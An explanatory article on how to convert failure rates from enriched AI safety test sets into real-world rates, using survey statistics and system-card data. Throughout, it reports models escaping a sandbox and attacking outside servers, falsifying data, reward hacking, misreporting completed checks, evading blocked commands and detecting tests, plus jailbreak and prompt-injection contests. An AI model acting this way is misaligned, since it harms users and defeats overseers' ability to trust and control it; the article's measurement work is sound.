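# Estimating real-world rates of rare dangerous model behaviors from enriched evaluation sets

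## Test rates, real-world rates and why rare failures are oversampled

To test the safety of a large language model, evaluators run it on a set of prompts or tasks and count how often it does something its developer wants to prevent, such as deceiving a user, explaining how to make a weapon or deleting files it had no permission to touch. Developers publish many of the resulting percentages in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a release. For most test cases, evaluators deliberately choose conversations and tasks in which a failure is likely, because a model may fail so rarely that a few thousand ordinary conversations would contain no failures.

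The failure rate on a test set describes the model's behavior on the chosen cases. The same model's failure rate in ordinary use is often hundreds of times lower, and estimating it from the test rate requires extra information about the cases and how the evaluators chose them. Pollsters, epidemiologists and drug-safety researchers have the same problem with their samples, and most of the available corrections come from their fields.

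### Failures, graders and target distributions

A *failure* is one occurrence of the behavior being measured, such as one deceptive answer. At scale, outputs are classified as failures or non-failures by a *grader*, which is an automated judge, monitor or classifier, now usually another language model with written instructions. Graders make mistakes, and evaluators find out how many by comparing the grader's labels with *adjudication*, the most trusted label available for a case, usually from careful human review.

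A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of true failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of non-failures it leaves unflagged. Suppose reviewers find 100 failures and 1,000 acceptable outputs in a batch, and the grader flagged 90 of the failures and 20 of the acceptable outputs. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 98%. The *apparent rate*, the share of cases the grader flags before any correction, is 110 in 1,100, or 10%, against a true rate of 9.1%. The two rates are close here only because failures are common in the batch. Reviewers' labels are also imperfect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that mental health clinicians rating ChatGPT's replies to distressed users agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

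The *target distribution* is the mix of real uses an estimate is meant to apply to, and it is usually narrower than all uses of the model. The *deployment rate* is the share of uses in that distribution in which a failure occurs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured failures in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They left out enterprise accounts, traffic from outside software, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so their rates apply to the conversations that remained.

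### What counts as one use

A deployment rate means little until it has a unit: turn, conversation, task or user. Take a model that fails in 10 of every 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply by the model. If failures strike turns independently with probability $p$, a conversation of $m$ turns contains at least one failure with probability

$$1-(1-p)^m \approx mp \quad \text{for small } p.$$

With $p = 0.0001$ and $m = 10$, this is 0.0009996, or about 1 conversation in 1,000. The same model therefore has a failure rate of 0.01% per response and about 0.1% per conversation.

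Independence is a strong assumption, though. A user who asks for one dangerous thing tends to ask again, and a model that has claimed to have run a test may stick to the claim for the rest of the chat. In the extreme case, every turn of an affected conversation is a failure, and only 1 conversation in 10,000 is affected. So for ten-turn conversations, the turn rate alone determines the conversation rate only to within a factor of ten.

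Published figures also vary with the unit counted. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures count occasions on which the model could fail, and it may have answered well. The unit also determines how many people a percentage represents. OpenAI told reporters in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. If the 2025 share still held, 0.07% of them would be about 840,000 people a week.

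Even a comparison between two models can depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it published a chart of factual errors in real ChatGPT traffic. The older model o3 got 12.7% of claims wrong and GPT-5's reasoning version got 4.5% wrong, so o3's error rate per claim was 2.8 times as high. But 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major error, compared with 4.8% of GPT-5's, so o3's rate per response was 4.6 times as high.

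### What a random sample costs

The obvious way to estimate a failure rate in deployment is to sample real uses at random and count the failures. For rare failures the sample must be enormous, and we can calculate the required size with a standard statistical method.

Suppose an evaluator draws $n$ independent cases from the target distribution and finds no failure. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

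$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

where the last step uses $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations with zero complications, for any series of more than 30 patients. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that no patient had in a trial.

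To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs 30,000 random cases with no failures. For a rate below 1 in a million, the evaluator needs 3 million. One failure in a sample of $n$ cases raises the upper bound on the rate from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the evaluator needs more cases to reach the same bound.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company used the new model to replay 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' work. Its monitor gave none of the results the highest severity label, which is for behavior that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the rate of such labels could still be as high as about one in 18,000 tasks of this kind. That limit is useful for internal coding work but weak for a product with a billion users.

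An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. If an evaluator checks 300 cases for one behavior and 30,000 for another and finds neither, the upper bounds are 1% and 0.01%. Treating these bounds as rates would make the first behavior seem a hundred times more common, only because fewer cases were checked. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds can mislead in this way when used in later predictions or decisions. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same problem in drug safety, where regulators require the rule of three, which can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is.

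Estimating the rate itself takes far more cases. The relative standard error of a count of $k$ rare events is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so an estimate good to within about 20% needs around 100 observed failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes a million random cases, and at 1 in a million it takes 100 million. At five minutes per case, human review of a million cases would take about 83,000 hours. Automated graders remove most of that work but introduce their own errors.

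Ordinary test suites are much smaller than these sizes. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares evaluations, which may cover thousands of examples, with deployed models, which may process billions of queries a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries has a 0.3% chance of appearing in a random test of 3,000 cases, but would occur about a thousand times in every billion real queries. Replaying real traffic in bulk helps only to a limited extent. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure with a rate of 1 in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance is about 10%.

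Evaluators therefore build an *enriched evaluation set*, a set of test cases chosen to make failures more common than in real use. With such a set, they need fewer cases to compare two models. Suppose one model fails in 1.0 of every 10,000 real uses and the other in 1.5. An evaluator needs roughly 785,000 random cases per model for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If an enriched set raises the two rates to 20% and 30%, about 290 cases per model are enough.

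### Two averages of the same failure rates

That saving has a price, which a short identity makes exact. Divide all possible cases into groups, or *strata*, such as "user asks about explosives" and "everything else". Let $f_h$ be the model's failure rate in stratum $h$, $t_h$ the stratum's share of the test set and $d_h$ its share of the target distribution. Then

$$\text{test rate} = \sum_h t_h f_h, \qquad \text{deployment rate} = \sum_h d_h f_h.$$

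The test rate and the deployment rate are both weighted averages of the same failure rates $f_h$, one for each stratum $h$. Enrichment changes only the weights, so anyone who knows each stratum's failure rate and its share of real use can compute the deployment rate from the test results.

In an invented example with two strata and two models, sensitive requests make up 1 in 1,000 real turns, but the evaluator fills 80% of the test set with them.

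| | Sensitive requests | All other turns | Test rate | Deployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test set | 80% | 20% | | |
| Share of real turns | 0.1% | 99.9% | | |
| Failure rate, model A | 5% | 1 per 100,000 | 4.0% | 6 per 100,000 |
| Failure rate, model B | 4% | 3 per 100,000 | 3.2% | 7 per 100,000 |

For model A the test rate is $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.00001$, or 4.0%. The deployment rate is $0.001 \times 0.05 + 0.999 \times 0.00001$, or 6 per 100,000, about 670 times lower. Model B does better than model A on the test but worse in deployment, because it fails more often in the ordinary conversations that make up nearly all the traffic. An evaluator with a test set of 1,000 cases would almost certainly miss this difference, because the expected number of failures in the 200 ordinary cases is only 0.006.

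Correcting a test rate with this identity requires each $f_h$ to be the same in testing and in real-world use. The two values differ if evaluators pick the worst sensitive requests instead of a representative sample, if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better, or if the grader is stricter with one set of cases than with the other. If $t_h = 0$ for a stratum because nobody thought to test that kind of use, the test results contain no data to reweight for it.

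In real data, the ratio of test rate to deployment rate varies greatly between behaviors. Williams and colleagues list GPT-5.4's failure rates on OpenAI's *Challenging Prompts* beside the rates they later measured in ChatGPT traffic. *Challenging Prompts* consists of production conversations in which earlier models had given poor answers. The last column divides the first rate by the second.

| Category of disallowed content | Challenging Prompts | Real use, per 100,000 turns | Ratio |
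|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

Violent content appeared two and a half times as common as sexual content on the hard set, but was only an eighth as common in real-world use. No multiplier could have converted the test rate for non-violent wrongdoing into the real rate, because the test rate was zero and the real rate was not. Automated graders produced both columns, so the exact ratios are only roughly reliable, but the three nonzero ratios span a twentyfold range, which is too wide for a single conversion factor to work in practice.

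OpenAI has nonetheless used one in a narrower case. For the gender stereotype test in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company chose prompts about ten times as difficult as normal traffic and reported the score divided by ten. Dividing by ten is accurate for a new model only if its failures are spread over easy and hard prompts in the same proportion as before. Models A and B above, with ratios of about 670 and 460, do not meet that condition.

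### Three questions behind one score

Readers of a system card tend to use a failure percentage to judge whether the model can fail in a given way, whether it fails more than its predecessor, and how often users will encounter the failure. An enriched set is good for showing whether a failure is possible, fair for comparing models, and bad for estimating real-world frequency.

One confirmed failure is enough to show that a failure can happen, even if the test that produced it was artificial. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly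 ruled it out. These results show that the model is capable of the behavior and that an explicit ban reduces it without eliminating it, but the percentages are not forecasts of real-world rates. The model also often suspected it was in a simulation, which weakens the inference to real systems.

A clean result is less informative than a failure. Astra did not try to attack the decoy servers OpenAI had planted in another hacking test, but OpenAI says this does not show that the model would respect every boundary in real settings.

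Enriched test sets have a mixed record of predicting how real-world failure rates change between models. In October 2025 OpenAI gave both hard-set scores and production estimates for an update to GPT-5. The share of replies that fell short of the company's standards dropped by 89% on the hard set and an estimated 65% in production for psychosis and mania, by 61% and 65% for self-harm, and by 94% and about 80% for emotional reliance. Both measures improved in all three categories, but by different amounts. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on Challenging Prompts, while Williams and colleagues found that it fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns in real use.

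OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra contain the same warning about their hard sets: "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." The Astra card includes similar warnings about its tests of teenagers' conversations, known jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals), factual errors that users had reported, and dishonesty in coding tasks.

The GPT-5.4 card also gives an estimated real-world rate. Before release, OpenAI ran the model on a broadly representative sample of recent conversations and estimated that 99.9534% of its outputs would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 outputs. The rate in use turned out to be 63.4 per 100,000. On the hard set, the same model's rate for the same category was 21,000 per 100,000.

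## How enriched test sets are built, and how each method distorts the rate

Some enriched sets, such as Challenging Prompts, collect conversations that earlier models handled badly. Others contain prompts that human or automated attackers wrote to make a model fail, invented scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, or scenarios that an automated auditor revises until the behavior appears.

To estimate a deployment rate from a test rate, an analyst needs each real case's *sampling probability*, the chance it had of entering the test set. Only reusing real conversations can provide this probability, and even then it is hard to determine.

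### Conversations on which earlier models failed

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 prompts at random from real traffic, and its model has a 1% chance of failing on each. The model fails on about 100, and the developer keeps those as a hard test set. If the developer reruns the same model on the set, each prompt again has a 1% chance of failure, so the model fails on about one, and the failure rate drops from 100% to 1%. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. The set is not enriched, because the model failed on these prompts by chance and they are no harder than the discarded ones.

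Real prompts differ in difficulty, which is why the method works at all. Let $p$ be the old model's chance of failing on a given prompt, $q$ the new model's chance, and $E$ the average over all prompts in real use. A prompt enters the set only if the old model fails on it, which happens with probability $p$, so the new model's expected failure rate on the set is

$$\frac{E[pq]}{E[p]} = E[q] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)}{E[p]}.$$

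Here $E[q]$ is the new model's deployment rate. All the enrichment comes from the covariance, which is large when both models tend to fail on the same prompts. If the model is unchanged, $q = p$ and the covariance is the variance of $p$.

For example, the old model might fail half the time on 100 hard prompts and 0.5% of the time on 9,900 easy ones, for an overall failure rate of about 1%. The first run yields about 50 failures on hard prompts and 50 on easy ones. Rerunning the model on those 100 prompts gives a failure rate of about 25%, which is 25 times the deployment rate but a quarter of the 100% that the developer saw when building the set. If the developer had kept only the prompts that failed in both of two runs, the rerun rate would be about 50% with the same model and traffic.

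A new model with the same failure rate in real use but a different 100 hard prompts would fail on about 0.75% of the old model's set. It would look 34 times safer than the old model, even though both fail equally often in use. Successive models from one developer share many weaknesses, so the real effect is smaller, but it always favors the model that wasn't used to build the set.

The GPT-6 Astra card, for example, reports results on a fixed set of jailbreaks that OpenAI collected from attacker models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI calls expected because the prompts were "designed to jailbreak earlier models". OpenAI also credits its robustness training for Astra's high scores. It took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, which guards against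 Astra having learned one attacker's style, but the older models are still at a disadvantage because the attackers originally targeted them.

The gender stereotype test whose score OpenAI divides by ten has the same problem. OpenAI chose the test's prompts because they produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, so dividing by ten makes any newer model with different weak spots look less biased than it is.

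In principle, the conversations in a set of past failures do have sampling probabilities. If the developer screened a fraction $s$ of its traffic, a conversation entered the set with probability $s \times p$, where $p$ is the old model's probability of failing on that prompt. But estimating $p$ for a single prompt requires rerunning the old model on it many times. Prompts on which the old model never fails can't enter the set, so it leaves out weaknesses that only the new model has. OpenAI describes the source and selection rule for Challenging Prompts but doesn't give the screening fraction.

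### Test rates divided by real rates

The data from Williams and colleagues extend the earlier comparison of test and real rates from four categories to nine and add GPT-5, which OpenAI released seven months before GPT-5.4.

| Category | Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.4 | Real use, per 100,000 turns, GPT-5.4 | Ratio, GPT-5.4 | Ratio, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 | 1,180 |
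| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 | 910 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 | 750 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 | 380 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 | 51 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 | 1,030 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 | 78 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 | 370 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the spread is noise, but noise cannot explain a range from 61 to 1,230. The self-harm rate for GPT-5.4 is based on about 26 cases in 700,000 conversations, which makes it uncertain by only about 20%.

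The ratios also change over time. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the ratio for hate fell sevenfold, because the test rate halved while the real rate more than tripled. The ratio for violent wrongdoing rose more than threefold. A developer who carefully measured each category's conversion factor on GPT-5 and applied it to GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of seven on hate and nearly right on violence, and could not have known in advance which factors would still hold.

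The two 0% test scores do not prove that the hard set understated the danger. All four GPT-5-series models in the comparison scored 0% on extremism, while the real rate varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 turns. But by the rule of three, zero failures on 300 prompts would still be consistent with a true test rate of 1%, which is 88 times the real rate of non-violent wrongdoing.

A curve fitted to past data estimates real rates better than a fixed factor does. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to the test rates and real rates of three earlier models, then used it to estimate GPT-5.4's real rate from its test rate. The estimates were within about a factor of two of the real rates in the seven categories with nonzero test rates. In the other two, the estimates were 0.7 and 0.1 per 100,000, while the real rates were 11.4 and 4.6. Fitting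 such a curve also requires production data from several releases, which outside evaluators do not have.

### Prompts written by attackers

Attack prompts come from people or programs trying to make a model fail, not from a sample of its use, so they have no sampling probability. They usually raise the failure rate, by an amount that depends on the attackers' skill and number of attempts.

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, runs public contests in which participants try to break anonymous models for prize money. For a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) across 22 models and 44 target behaviors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, lists 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts (2.8%) for a contest in November 2026. Per-model rates in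 that contest ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%.

The choice of unit matters even more here than in ordinary traffic. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants in the November contest (26%) broke anything, and they averaged 133 breaks each. A company that wants to know how often its own users will get dangerous help would need to know how many of them attack the model, how good they are at it and how long they keep trying, which the 2.8% figure doesn't measure.

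The number of attempts can account for most of the difference between two published rates. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email to hijack an agent that reads it. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with its own automated attacker, 0.21% of the queries led to a successful injection. Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 curated attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts per scenario would succeed. If OpenAI's attacker had 15 independent tries at 0.21% each, it would succeed at least once in 3.1% of scenarios. That leaves a factor of 2.7 between 3.1% and 8.5% to be explained by stronger attacks or other differences between the tests.

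Old attacks instead lower the measured failure rate, because developers train on them. Both prompt-injection tests in the GPT-5.4 card use held-out data from a set that OpenAI used for training, and OpenAI notes that they do not measure resistance to new attacks. By the Astra card, OpenAI had retired its earlier injection tests because recent models nearly always passed them. Challenging Prompts also replaced an older set that had become too easy. When developers switch to harder tests as models improve, the failure rates in successive system cards are not comparable over time.

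### Scenarios that tempt an agent

For agents, which take actions such as running commands and sending emails, evaluators often invent the whole situation, including the task, the tools and an opportunity to misbehave. No real user supplied the case, so again there is no sampling probability. The opportunity is present in every run, which raises the measured rate. A scenario can also lower it, for instance if the model detects the test and behaves better.

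The GPT-6 Astra card has results for the same two models on many such scenarios. The last row of the table, unlike the others, comes from OpenAI's replay of its employees' real coding tasks.

| Behavior tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a decoy server during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
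| Falsifying research data (Apollo Research) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Unintended outcomes in office software, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with a confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Trying to get around a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Severe misbehavior in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Sol's failure rate is 5% to 64% on the invented scenarios and 0.135% on replays of real tasks. The gap is partly due to different thresholds for failure. The 0.135% includes only actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, whereas the test of warnings and barriers mostly involves low stakes. OpenAI found milder flagged behavior, such as overstated confidence, in 19.5% of Sol's replayed runs and 13.6% of Astra's.

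Scenario design affects the measured gap between models as well as each model's measured rate. In a test of deception in coding, OpenAI selected tasks likely to make models falsely claim that they had finished work or run checks. It also left out the standard instructions its products use to discourage deception. Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When OpenAI gave the models a task that needed a web search but removed the search tool, Sol failed to admit the problem ten times as often as Astra. On the replayed tasks, Sol's rate of severe misbehavior was about twice Astra's. It would be hard to say from these numbers how much safer Astra is, even if everyone agreed on what counts as a failure.

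Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception and sabotage, found the largest gap. It gave both models a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100, so Sol's rate was about 210 times Astra's. Apollo then ran Astra another 20,000 times with prompts that explained how inaccurate data would harm the models concerned, and found no false labels. By the rule of three, the rate with the explanation is below 0.015%, at least eleven times lower than without it. It is unclear which prompt is closer to what a real researcher would write. Apollo gives the low rates little weight, partly because Astra often recognized that it was being tested.

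The office-software tests show how a single instruction can change the measured rate. OpenAI built these tasks with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, but each could be completed safely. Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant runs without a policy on when to ask for approval, and in 7.4% with it. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Users get the policy by default, so the lower figures are closer to the real product, though the tasks still contain far more traps than ordinary office work.

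A different scenario can reverse the ranking. Astra did better than Sol on every row of the table, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than either Sol or the older GPT-5.5. In AISI's test, language models simulated the entire hacking exercise, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. OpenAI's decoy-server test also used hacking exercises without production safeguards, but Astra made no attacks in that test.

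An average over many scenarios is less sensitive to any single design choice. Gray Swan tests for *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to get a task marked as done, and averages the share of runs where the agent cheated over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

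Differences that large probably reflect something real about the models. But the average weights all 25 scenarios equally, however often each situation arises in real work. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. Its real rate would be at least 10% if that situation made up a tenth of a company's tasks, but could be close to zero if it made up one task in a million. The published uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, is 1.2% to 7.8%, but it doesn't account for how the 25 scenarios differ from anyone's actual workload.

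Testing agents one at a time could give a very different rate from testing them in teams, even with the same model, and both rates could be right for the conditions tested. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the shared record held any work by teammates. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The deployment rate therefore depends on how often real agents see each other cheat.

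Better grading does not remove the distortion. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted detectable shortcuts in a well-known set of command-line tasks, so that software can identify cheating without a human or a language model as judge. By contrast, when AISI used a language model to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, it treated the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor might miss cases. Planted shortcuts give cleaner labels, but the result is a conditional rate:

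$$\text{deployment rate} = P(\text{shortcut available}) \times P(\text{model takes it} \mid \text{available}).$$

If a model takes 10% of planted shortcuts and 1 in 200 real tasks contains one, it cheats on 0.05% of real tasks. The test measures only the 10%. The calculation also assumes that real shortcuts are as easy to find and as tempting as the planted ones.

### Auditors that revise the scenario

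In automated auditing, one language model, the auditor, writes a scenario, runs the target model through it, reads the transcript and changes the scenario to make misbehavior more likely. It repeats this until the behavior appears or the budget runs out. This selects the most successful version the auditor tried. That scenario has no sampling probability, and it is hard to see how to define one, since nobody can list the scenarios the auditor might have written.

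The search raises the measured rate in two ways, one of which is chance. Suppose an auditor tries 50 versions of a scenario, runs each 20 times, and the model's true failure rate is 5% in all of them. Each version produces one failure on average, but the version with the most failures will have at least three in 98% of such searches and at least four in 55%, so the auditor will usually report a rate of 15% or more. Rerunning that version and counting only the new samples removes this error, just as it does for prompts selected on past failures.

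A rerun does not remove the second effect. If the versions really differ, the search finds one on which the model often fails, and the rerun will give a high rate that is accurate for that version. But that is the rate for only one version out of 50, which the auditor picked because it was the worst. Reporting how many versions the auditor tried would help readers, because a failure that appears on the third attempt probably needs less unusual conditions than one that appears on the three-hundredth.

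Human designers revise scenarios in the same way. OpenAI writes that it "repeatedly revised" its message-board test to elicit the behavior. In this test, an agent with a browsing task comes across a board full of instructions to leak private information or approve illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%; Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. If OpenAI revised the test by trying it on Sol, some of that gap arises because the designers looked for Sol's weak spots and had no comparable chance to look for Astra's, as with the jailbreak set.

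### What random samples would miss

All these methods find failures that a random sample would almost never contain, which is the argument for using them. In July 2026, as Faisal recounts, OpenAI agents taking a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. OpenAI then built the decoy-server test from the hardest ExploitGym problems, and Sol attacked the decoys in 55.4% of runs.

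Suppose a comparable situation arises once in a million coding tasks, and the model attacks 55.4% of the time when it does. A random sample of 54,218 tasks, the size of OpenAI's replay, would have a 3% chance of containing at least one attack. Five runs of the purpose-built scenario would have a 98% chance of producing one. Those five runs would be more useful than the whole random sample to a developer deciding whether a model needs more training or tighter controls, even though they don't measure how often the situation arises.

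Anthropic made a similar argument after testing OpenAI's models in 2025. According to VentureBeat, the company said that simulated high-stakes scenarios are likely to catch behaviors that seldom appear in ordinary testing with real users, and that designing them involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom", too many for a single team to explore. Williams and colleagues rely on representative traffic for their own method, but they agree that stress tests are still necessary for rare catastrophic failures, particularly when a new model can do things that no past conversation would have called for.

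Designers can only write scenarios for failures they have thought of. GPT-5.1 began regularly using its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Evaluators would be unlikely to think of testing for such odd behavior, but it was common enough that an automated audit of ordinary conversations would have caught it before release.

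## Weighting results back when the sampling probabilities are known

A developer can oversample risky conversations and still estimate how often failures occur in deployment if it draws the cases at random from real traffic and records each one's chance of selection. Williams and colleagues suggest this as a next step for their method, to estimate the rates of failures too rare to appear in a uniform sample. Survey statisticians worked out the necessary corrections between the 1930s and the 1950s.

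### One over the sampling probability

Suppose a developer samples 1 in 20 of the conversations that look risky and 1 in 2,000 of the rest. Each failure in the risky sample then represents about 20 failures in real traffic, and each failure in the other sample represents about 2,000. Adding up these weights estimates the total number of failures in real traffic, and dividing that total by the number of all conversations in the traffic estimates the failure rate.

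Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, put this in general form. Let $y_i$ be 1 if conversation $i$ is a failure and 0 if it is not, $\pi_i$ its sampling probability, $N$ the number of conversations in the target distribution and $s$ the sample. The estimated deployment rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in s} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

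The estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over all the samples the developer could have drawn equals the true rate. Conversation $i$ enters the sample with probability $\pi_i$ and adds $y_i/\pi_i$ when it does, so its expected contribution is $\pi_i \times y_i/\pi_i = y_i$. The expected contributions of all $N$ conversations sum to the true number of failures. An inaccurate risk score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. As the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* states, the argument requires every $\pi_i$ to be greater than zero.

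Random selection is more reliable than hand-picking cases that look representative. Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) describes how the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample's averages on seven characteristics matched the whole country's. The sample often matched the country poorly on other characteristics. Similarly, test conversations picked to match real traffic in topic and language may still have a different failure rate.

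When the developer samples at a single rate within each stratum, the sampling probability is $n_h/N_h$, the number of cases sampled from stratum $h$ divided by the number it contains. The estimate and its variance become

$$\hat p = \sum_h d_h \hat f_h, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \sum_h d_h^2\,\frac{f_h(1-f_h)}{n_h},$$

where $d_h$ is again the stratum's share of real use, $f_h$ its true failure rate and $\hat f_h$ the failure rate in the sample. The variance formula, from the companion chapter *Stratification*, holds when each sample is a small part of its stratum. Because it squares $d_h$, a stratum with most of the traffic can produce most of the uncertainty even if it has few failures.

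### An estimate that rests on one conversation

Suppose a developer uses a lightweight classifier to give each of 10 million conversations a risk score and labels the top 1% high risk. The developer then grades 5,000 conversations drawn at random from each stratum and finds 100 failures in the high-risk sample and one in the other sample.

| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in real use | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
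| Conversations sampled | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures found | 100 | 1 |
| Weight of each | 20 | 1,980 |
| Estimated failures in real use | 2,000 | 1,980 |

Pooling the two samples gives 101 failures in 10,000 conversations, or 1.01%. The weighted estimate is 3,980 failures in 10 million, or about 0.04%, which is 25 times lower. About half of that estimate comes from one conversation. It would fall to 0.02% if a reviewer decided that conversation was acceptable, and rise to 0.06% if the sample had included one more like it.

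The standard error is 0.020 percentage points, and the low-risk stratum accounts for 99% of the variance. A simple random sample of 10,000 conversations would have the same standard error but would contain only about four failures. The enriched sample gave the developer 101 failures to study but did not make the estimate of the overall rate more precise.

The usual 95% interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from almost zero to 0.08%. Both ends are too low. High-risk conversations alone contribute 0.02%, give or take 0.004 percentage points, so the true rate is very unlikely to be near zero. One failure in 5,000 low-risk conversations is also compatible with a failure rate of about $4.7/5{,}000$, which would raise the low-risk contribution to 0.09% and the total to 0.11%.

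If the developer had found no low-risk failures, the weighted rate would be 0.02%, and the variance formula would wrongly assign the low-risk stratum no uncertainty. By the rule of three, up to $3/5{,}000$ of low-risk conversations could still be failures, which would add about 0.06 percentage points to the overall rate, three times the high-risk contribution. To lower that bound to 0.002%, a tenth of the high-risk contribution, the developer would need to check about 150,000 low-risk conversations and find no failures. A better risk score would hardly reduce this number, because the bound depends on how many low-risk conversations the developer checks.

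### How to divide the sample

For a fixed total sample, Neyman showed that the variance is smallest when

$$n_h \propto N_h S_h,$$

where $S_h$ is the standard deviation of the outcome within stratum $h$. Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*. It takes more cases from strata that are large or whose outcomes vary more. For a rare failure, $S_h$ is close to $\sqrt{f_h}$, so the best sampling rate rises with the square root of the failure rate. In the example, high-risk conversations fail 100 times as often as the others, so the developer should sample them at ten times the rate. The equal split sampled them at 99 times the rate.

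Neyman allocation would take about 9,100 of the 10,000 conversations from the low-risk stratum because most of the uncertainty is there, even though those conversations almost never fail. The standard error would fall from 0.020 to 0.015 points, which is what a random sample of about 17,000 would give.

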